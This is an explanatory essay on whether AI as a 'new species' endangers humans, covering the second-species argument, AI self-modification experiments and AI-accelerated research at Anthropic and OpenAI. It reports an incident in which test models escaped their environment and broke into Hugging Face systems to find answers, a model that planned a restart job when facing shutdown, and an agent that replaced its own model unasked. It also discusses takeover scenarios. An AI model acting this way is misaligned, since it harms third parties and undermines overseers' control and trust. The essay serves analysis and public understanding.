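# Would a deliberately created AI species be inherently dangerous to its human creators?

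## What does it mean to call AI a new species, and why would that be dangerous?

Some researchers describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a new species. They mean a lasting population of artificial agents with their own goals, existing alongside humans and perhaps one day governing them. The word is an analogy and doesn't imply that these systems are biologically alive. The worry is that humans control the planet because they are more capable than other animals, so they may lose that control if they build something more capable than themselves. It is much less clear whether the danger would come from the nature of such machines, from how people usually build them, or from circumstances that people could change.

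### How well the word fits

The usual textbook definition of a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Bacteria divide instead of mating, so biologists also think of species as lineages, which are branches of a family tree whose members inherit traits from common ancestors. AI fits the lineage idea fairly well. A company usually builds a new model with code, data and methods from the last one, and the new model inherits many of the old one's traits as a result. AI systems also face competition, as organisms do. They need chips, electricity and land, all of which have other uses, and developers keep the models that perform well and retire the rest.

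Other features of a species don't apply to AI. AI systems don't mate, and they have no body that ages, though they do need hardware. It is also hard to say what counts as one individual. A trained model is a file, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. The individual might be the file, one running copy, or a group of copies working on the same job. This matters because people who think of AI as a species may picture members that each want to stay alive, and it isn't obvious which of these would be trying to survive.

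Some terms from AI research are more precise. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats, people and companies. A goal is an outcome that an agent's actions reliably push towards. An AI system can have a goal in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge collections of numbers called weights. A program sets these weights during training, rather than an engineer writing them by hand. It shows the network examples, or lets the network act and scores the results, and then adjusts the weights towards values that would have done better. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a text, and developers then usually reward them for good answers and completed tasks.

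Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Training can make a system very capable without aligning it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made this point in Toronto in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things" (Freedom Bunker, *That’s Terrifying*, 2026).

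### Where the worry came from

The idea is older than electronic computers. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler traced the descent of machines from the lever to the engines of a great steamship, and suggested that usefulness to humans shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He concluded that people were making their own successors.

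Butler expected the machines that succeeded humans to treat them kindly. Humans would become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and machines would look after them because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still called for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke (it imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but its point about dependence is serious. Butler noted that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own.

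Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* recounts how Butler later reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of self-improvement in the mid-1960s. A machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so set off what he called an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to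 tell people how to keep it under control.

Russell gave the worry its best-known modern form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In Campanella's (2024) account of the name, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the human line about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, yet humans came to dominate the world.

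Gorillas' ancestors did not design humans and had no say in what humans would want, but people who build AI do have a say in what it will want, even if their control over the result is poor. The gorilla problem therefore shows how a gap in capability can harm the weaker side, but it is a much worse guide to what the stronger side will try to do.

### The second species argument

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to turn the picture into an explicit argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, Ngo called it the "second species" argument and gave it four premises. With the reasons that he attached to them, they run roughly as follows:

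1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale, long-term goals. Many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and some of the resulting goals will widen in scope.
3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
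4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through better intelligence, technology and coordination. How likely this is depends on the speed of development, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well humans cooperate.

If all four hold, humanity becomes the second most powerful "species" on Earth and loses the ability to shape a future it values. Ngo argued only that there is a significant chance of this outcome if people make no concerted effort to prevent it.

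Because the argument is a chain, its probability is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Each term is the chance of one premise given the earlier ones. Ngo published no numbers, but as an illustration, four premises at 80% each give a combined probability of about 41%, and four at 50% each give about 6%. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion. In the conclusion to the same work, Ngo said he was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. He also conceded that his reasoning about AI goals might rely too much on human psychology.

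At least part of the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2020, because AI agents already carry out long tasks on their own and in groups. Its claim about large-scale goals is less settled, since an agent can work persistently at a narrow task without having any goals for the wider world.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out a looser version of the argument. It says that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive abilities, that AI will have abilities superior to ours, and that humans will therefore lose control. This version doesn't mention goals, which makes it sound more like a law of nature than Ngo's. The omission also makes it weaker, because it leaves unexplained why the more capable party would act against the other. AI Impacts also lists doubts about the first step, such as the fact that elephants don't dominate moths. The philosopher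 Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes the species comparison as a two-sentence explanation of the risk, but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He treats it as a prompt for intuition, like the intuition that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. That seems right, since the analogy is a reason to examine the premises closely but not a substitute for them.

### Species or tool?

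The idea that AI is a new species has prominent supporters in late 2026. One is Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he described AI as "a second species which vastly outnumbers and outsmarts humans", according to Freedom Bunker. Sources differ on whether he thinks this species already exists. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports him as saying that humanity has already created it, while the summary published with his lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), describes billions of superhuman agents as something that could come soon. Hinton told the Guardian in October that people are creating beings of a different kind, according to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo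 de esta tecnología* (2026). The economics writer Noah Smith reached a similar view in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), partly because AI is increasingly writing its own next version.

The rival view is that AI is a tool and will remain one however good it gets. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its usual name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and explicitly reject treating it as a separate species. Others reject the psychology that calling AI a species seems to imply. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who sees no reason for machines to have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker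 Nvidia, called Hinton's 10–20% estimate of the risk of extinction unscientific and harmful. His objection is narrower, because someone can reject the estimate without thinking that AI is just a tool.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity task in a closed environment when the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to look for the answers to the test. Infobae reports that some people in the industry saw the incident as a preview of worse to come, while others accused them of projecting human traits onto systems that only follow instructions.

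Even an AI that only follows instructions could be dangerous, according to Russell, if it is very competent and people can't specify everything they care about. He argues that such a machine would resist being switched off because it can't achieve its objective once it is off, not because it fears death. Hinton reasons the same way in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, saying that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, and that human well-being isn't that goal. Anyone who argues that AI is safe because it only follows instructions therefore already accepts one of the premises behind the worry, that AI pursues the goals it is given. They would still have to show that people will keep the ability to notice a bad result and stop it.

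The incident doesn't settle that question. According to the summary of Christiano's lectures, it followed nearly the same path as a takeover attempt, but the models did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

### Three meanings of "inherently dangerous"

People who call AI inherently dangerous can mean claims of very different strength.

- Dangerous necessarily: no design or precaution would make it safe. Example: any mind smarter than its makers ends up overriding them, whatever goals they gave it.
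- Dangerous by default: it is dangerous unless someone does specific work to prevent this. Example: a nuclear reactor is dangerous unless engineers control the reaction.
- Dangerous only in some circumstances: the harm depends on the setting or the user. Example: an AI system is harmless in a sealed laboratory and harmful once a careless company connects it to the internet.

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the first claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) presents their argument as being about superhuman AI built with present methods, which makes it a very strong claim about what would happen by default.

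Most of the well-known warnings belong in the default group too. Russell thinks catastrophe is almost inevitable if developers keep giving machines fixed objectives, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Hinton said in October that humanity would be "toast" without AI that cares about people (International Business Times, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026). Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies. He acknowledges that no quantitative model supports any such number.

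Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raises the third kind of concern. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he warns that even perfectly controlled superintelligences would be a new artificial species that obeys a handful of people. The danger to everyone else would then depend on who those people are.

### What the argument needs

Ngo's premises barely cover self-modification, although he did expect AI systems improving one another to be important in reaching superintelligence. We can conclude that a non-human AI able to change itself would be dangerous to its makers only if four things are true.

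1. AI systems gain large powers to change themselves or to build their successors. Without this step a danger may remain, but self-change isn't its cause.
2. Their goals conflict with human goals, either from the start or because the changes alter them. A system that rewrote itself and still wanted what people want would be no enemy.
3. Correction fails. People don't notice the conflict in time, or they notice and can't retrain the system or shut it down.
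4. The two sides find no stable way of living together. Conflicting goals don't always lead to ruin, since humans with opposed interests often trade, bargain or keep out of each other's way.

The steps also affect one another. Butler expected the machines to be kind to people because they would always need people to make more of them, which is an answer to the fourth step. That answer no longer works if AI systems can build their own successors and run the factories and power stations those successors depend on.

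## What can an artificial mind change about itself that a living one cannot?

The argument depends on AI systems having unusual power to change themselves or build their successors. Most of that power comes from the fact that the same program runs identically on different digital computers. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls this kind of computation immortal. If a fire destroys the computer, anyone with a copy of the weights can load them onto another one and keep running the system.

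In mortal computation, by contrast, what a system has learned works only on the hardware that learned it. Hinton was describing low-power analog chips that rely on the quirks of their own circuits, but brains have the same limitation. The connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless in another's, because no two brains have the same wiring. So teachers have to get students to imitate them, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Digital computers avoid this limitation, but they use a lot of energy and need very precisely made chips.

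"Immortal" is slightly misleading, since it only means that a backup can outlast the machine. Deleting every copy of the weights still destroys the system, and at present people usually hold the copies.

### What follows from being digital

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala surveyed the advantages that a mind running on a computer might have, whether it is an AI or an "upload" (a hypothetical human mind copied into software). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list of ten advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprints that list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

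The ability to copy itself is probably the most important difference. A human needs nine months of gestation and two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and Sotala cites an American estimate that raising a child costs $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years alone. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it, and it starts with everything the original knew.

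Speed is harder to compare. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. That ten-million-fold difference is between components and doesn't measure how fast each system thinks, and a large neural network needs billions of operations to produce one word. Still, even a small speed advantage adds up. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year.

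Adding more chips helps less than one might expect, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can be done in parallel, 1,000 processors finish it only about 9.9 times faster than one. The same limit applies to a thousand copies of an artificial mind working on one project, although they could also take on a bigger project or a thousand separate ones.

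Software can also restart from a saved state. Sotala describes an upload that saves a snapshot of itself while rested and goes back to it when tired. Today's chatbots already do something like this, since each new conversation starts from the same weights however long the last one was. Their stored memories are usually text or database entries, so a program can delete or rewrite one exactly, which nobody can do to a human memory. A digital mind could also test a risky change on thousands of copies and delete the failures.

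Retraining is the one area where living minds still have a clear advantage. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change its weights, and that training a network on something new can abruptly overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to avoid this partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes more slowly. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a related complaint from Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that deployed models stop learning and human experts have to retrain them.

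Developers keep a model's weights fixed partly by choice. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that fixed weights help people trust a model, because what worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user and raise new security problems.

### Four kinds of change

People use "self-modification" for several quite different things, and current systems are much better at some of them than others.

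| Change | Can a current system do it alone? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its instructions, memory or surrounding code | Yes | Permission to edit the files |
| Updating its weights | Yes, for some small models | Access to the weights, problems to learn from, and a suitable chip |
| Designing and training a successor | Only parts of the work, for a leading model | Research judgement, a great deal of data, many chips and the money for them |
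| Being changed by someone else | It doesn't need to do anything | Another person or AI with access |

An AI agent is a model plus the software around it, which gives the model standing instructions, stores its notes and connects it to tools. Editing that software can change the agent's behaviour a lot without changing the model. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes an agent that learns this way. When the agent fails at a task, a separate language model writes a short rule, such as backing up files before destroying them, and adds it to the agent's instructions. On a test covering 44 simulated workdays, these rules alone improved one model's accuracy by up to 32% in relative terms. This kind of change takes few resources and is easy to inspect, and someone can undo it by deleting a line.

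Changing the weights usually takes a training program. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage and wrote out its implications, and a program that the researchers built and ran then trained the model on that text. When the model answered questions about the passages without seeing them, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%. An agent can sometimes carry out the whole process itself. In a test reported in TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, an agent with full access to a system, told only to fix wrong answers, retrained and replaced the model it was running on.

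In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neural network can work out which of its own weights to change. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to maths problems, tools for reading and writing its weights, and a limited number of trial runs, and they blocked all ordinary training. The model often failed problems because it repeated itself until it ran out of space. In its best session, it found that raising one setting by the same amount across many layers made this happen less often. After a few hours on one chip, its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

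I think this mostly defeats the objection, but the result is narrower than it sounds. The model found its edits by measuring and testing, as an engineer would, and had no special insight into itself. It gave up without submitting an edit in five of its first eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Its best edit fixed a bad habit, which is easier than adding a new ability. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

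Sotala had expected the difficulty to depend on how intelligence works. If a compact theory explains it, a mind could improve itself systematically, but if it is a collection of special tricks, progress would be slow. We can't tell from the experiment which is right, but it shows that a model can repair some faults without such a theory.

Building a successor is a much bigger job. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research "intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to develop or release. Open-ended research seems harder to automate. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that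 had six days to answer real research questions. They ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at recognising dead ends, and reviewers rejected both of their papers. Newer models may well do better.

Finally, someone else can change the system, and most large changes to AI systems still happen this way. Another AI can now make these changes too. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a model with 0.8 billion weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed up that study and reports a gain of 29.45 points on the same test from changing just 1,023 values. But Astra kept the original weights in six of the follow-up's 16 attempts, and it found much smaller gains in a stronger model that had fewer obvious faults to fix.

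### A thousand copies and a thousand people

The small model that Astra edited is also an example of how fast a skill can spread. It rarely stops reasoning in time to give an answer. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained it on its own correct answers, changing only 139,750 of its weights, and its accuracy on a maths test rose from 15.4% to 45.5%. Producing the full set of training answers took about 58 minutes on one chip and the training took at most nine more, so one copy can learn the skill in about 67 minutes.

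Suppose a company wants a thousand copies of an AI to have the skill. Each changed weight takes two bytes, plus about four more to record its position, so the skill fits in a file of about 0.84 megabytes. Sending that file to a thousand machines transfers 840 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds over a one-gigabit connection. Every copy then has exactly the same skill.

Now suppose that a thousand people need to learn something that takes 20 hours, in classes of 25, and that everyone who finishes can teach the next class. One person teaches 25, those 26 teach 650 more, and a third round easily covers the rest. At 20 hours a week this takes three weeks, which is quite fast. But the learners still spend about 20,000 hours between them, and some will learn it badly. If L is the time one learner needs, N is the number of learners and c is the time to send one file, the totals are:

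people: N × L

copies: L + N × c

The two skills aren't equally hard, so the comparison only shows how the time needed grows with the number of learners. Books and videos can also reach a thousand people almost instantly, but each person still has to study them. A mistake would also reach all thousand copies in those seven seconds, whereas a thousand students would probably make different mistakes.

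Copies can also learn different things at the same time and combine them. In Hinton's version, each copy studies different data and they all average their weight changes:

new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change₁₀₀₀) / 1000

A 2025 talk, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, described digital systems as millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. Averaging weight changes works well when copies of a model start from the same weights and learn at the same time. If only one copy in a thousand had learned something, averaging would shrink its change to a thousandth of its size, so it would be better to send the whole change to every copy.

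Combining skills that copies learned separately takes more care. Syed added his edit to Astra's and tested the result with a longer limit on reasoning. Astra's edit alone scored 52.1%. Adding Syed's at half strength raised the score to 62.2%, but adding it at full strength lowered it to 49.7% because the model stopped thinking too soon.

### Don't people do this too?

People change themselves through study, medicine and culture. Sotala accepts that new technology and better forms of organisation have been a limited kind of recursive self-improvement, but argues that the core of the human brain has stayed the same. Drugs can alter mood or attention, but they act on the whole brain and mostly wear off. Gene editing might do more one day, but editing an embryo changes the child, not the person who chose the edit, and the results take decades to appear. The difference between artificial and living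 minds in their ability to change themselves is therefore one of degree, though it is very large.

*Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI* describes a scenario of runaway change. A robot begins with something like a human fitness programme or further education, then redesigns its software and body faster and faster until it is unrecognisable within weeks. Software edits might happen at that pace, but new hardware has to come from factories, and the robot would need access to them.

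Today the largest models also depend on data centres that people own, power and can switch off. Sotala noted that a digital mind can copy itself only as fast as it can get hardware. He estimated that one could run about 12,000 copies of itself on hacked home computers, but he assumed a mind that needs far less computing power than many estimates for a human brain, and home computers a hundred times faster than those of 2012.

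I find the objection convincing for the largest models but weak for small ones. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it runs on a single chip of a kind that many companies and universities own. The limit also isn't inherent to artificial minds, because it depends on how big useful models have to be and who controls the chips, and both could change.

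### Is the result the same agent?

Fan and colleagues' model edited a copy of itself while its own weights stayed fixed. If it submitted the edit, the copy replaced it. One could say that the model improved itself, or that it built a slightly different model and then went out of use.

People rarely have to ask what makes someone the same agent over time, because each person has one body and one continuous set of memories. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that many moral intuitions rest on facts about humans that need not hold for digital minds. A software agent could be the file of weights, one running copy, or a series of versions that carry on the same work and goals. If the weights define the agent, even a tiny edit creates a new one, but if the work and goals define it, a successor with completely different weights might count as the same agent.

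Sotala suggests that an upload with many copies might accept its own deletion as long as other copies survive. In October 2026, Inc. Russia reported a somewhat similar case at OpenAI. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read that an update might shut down its instance. Its reasoning log included a plan to set up an outside job that could restart it, but it dropped the plan. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. It then moved itself to the new environment, where the work continued after the running program ended. The OpenAI researcher who disclosed the case didn't consider it misalignment, but thought this sort of preparation for a shutdown could make other incidents worse.

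The word "self-modification" suggests that whoever makes the change will still be there afterwards and will benefit from it. If the result is a different agent, an AI that cares about its own survival has a reason not to build it, and an AI that cares about its goals has to consider whether the new version will share them. People face the same question about goals whenever they train a model. They can test the new version while it is stored as a file, before it replaces the old one. Fan and colleagues recommend this testing, and they recommend that a person approve every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it.

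## How far does AI already improve AI, and could the process run away?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. It requires gains that build on one another, which the gains made by Fan and colleagues' model never did. Small versions of this loop already exist, and at the largest AI companies people and AI systems now run a much bigger one together. It is less clear whether the loop would keep speeding up if AI systems ran it without people.

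### A small loop that works

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, whose software gives a language model one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then works like this:

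1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

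The weaker agents are worth keeping because a change that does nothing useful by itself can make a better one possible later. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own solutions.

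The final scores were lower when the original agent made all the changes than when improved agents could make changes. So the improved agents were better at making improvements, which makes the loop recursive.

The loop was still narrow. The language model's weights stayed fixed because retraining would have cost too much, so the agents only got better at using the same model. They also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself. This is reasonable when everything the agent can change is code, but training a better model takes much more than coding.

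Other systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit their own procedure for making improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores whole branches of the agents' family tree instead of single agents, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

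### What Anthropic reports

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its use of AI to develop AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value.

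Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, thinks the figure is still informative. He argues that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A comment on Kwa's post helps explain why. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needed a fixed amount of both. Even instant coding could at most double their output, because the other work would still take as long. An eightfold rise in code means either that the other work isn't such a strict limit or that much of the extra code adds little. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the second explanation seems quite plausible, since people write more throwaway code when it takes no effort.

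Anthropic also asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI system, run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

That is a huge improvement in a year, but the multiple depends on how badly the starting code runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test with a much harder starting point. Volunteers had spent almost two years competing to train a small language model quickly, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on this. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that the volunteers'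 labour cost about $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models would probably do better. Still, the two tests together suggest that AI can find easy gains extremely fast and then slows down a lot, as people do.

Anthropic tested judgement as well as speed. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose the next step from the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The best model's step won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's won 64% of the time in April 2026.

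This test favours the models, because it only includes moments when the person chose badly. Anthropic therefore ran it again on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both figures apply to the same model, it would beat a researcher on most decisions only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns:

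0.64 × m + 0.20 × (1 − m) > 0.5, so m > 0.68

where m is the share of wrong turns. That seems far too high for a leading laboratory. A model like this would be useful as a second opinion when a project is going badly, but it wouldn't be ready to run the project.

Results can differ greatly when people choose the problem and the scoring in advance. In April, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the score partly measures how well they fitted the test.

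### An outside measurement

All of these figures come from a company describing its own product. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR takes no payment for such work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free use of their models.

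METR's main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence it saw, METR also estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

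METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that figure is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

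AI has helped improve AI mostly by assisting people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This may be changing. The podcaster Luisa Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people still supervising.

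Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing, including estimates of the acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. McCandlish said publishing it would give other companies a road map for going faster. That is a sensible reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement, particularly for the 80% figure.

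In Rodriguez's account, the philosopher Toby Ord has the best objection to the 1.9 figure. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress has sped up only about 1.4 times. Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview gives him some support. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, the company interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in. He may well be right, but readers can't assess the parts that were left out.

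Part of the acceleration might also come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of it by faster growth in spending and other inputs, although they don't establish how much AI contributed. The change at OpenAI looks smaller. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of a similar index, while the research group Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. That is only about 17% faster, though the two figures come from different calculations.

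Anthropic no longer disputes METR's headline figure. Under Anthropic's safety policy, two years of progress in one year is a threshold for stronger precautions. In August the company said it hadn't reached that threshold, but Rodriguez reports that it now says it has, in its latest filing to go public.

OpenAI's own data show that AI helps much more with some research tasks than with others. *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though some of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named behind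 GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights.

### From faster progress to an explosion

Good expected an intelligence explosion to come from each generation of machines designing a more capable one, so doubling the pace of research once doesn't qualify. His argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If the first improvement adds 10 points to some score and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

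Economists use a simple model of research to make the question more exact:

growth rate of software = (research effort)^L × (software level)^(−B)

The software level is how much useful AI work a company can get from a fixed set of chips. L measures how much the pace of software improvement rises with research effort. At L = 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and L is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. B measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

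Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software level doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to the software level. Choosing units so that both start at 1, the formula becomes:

growth rate of software = (software level)^(L − B)

If L is greater than B, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and progress speeds up. If B is greater, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(B − L) times as long as the last one. With L = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, that factor is 0.71 at B = 0.5 and 1.19 at B = 1.25:

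| Doubling | Months at B = 0.5 | Months at B = 1 | Months at B = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
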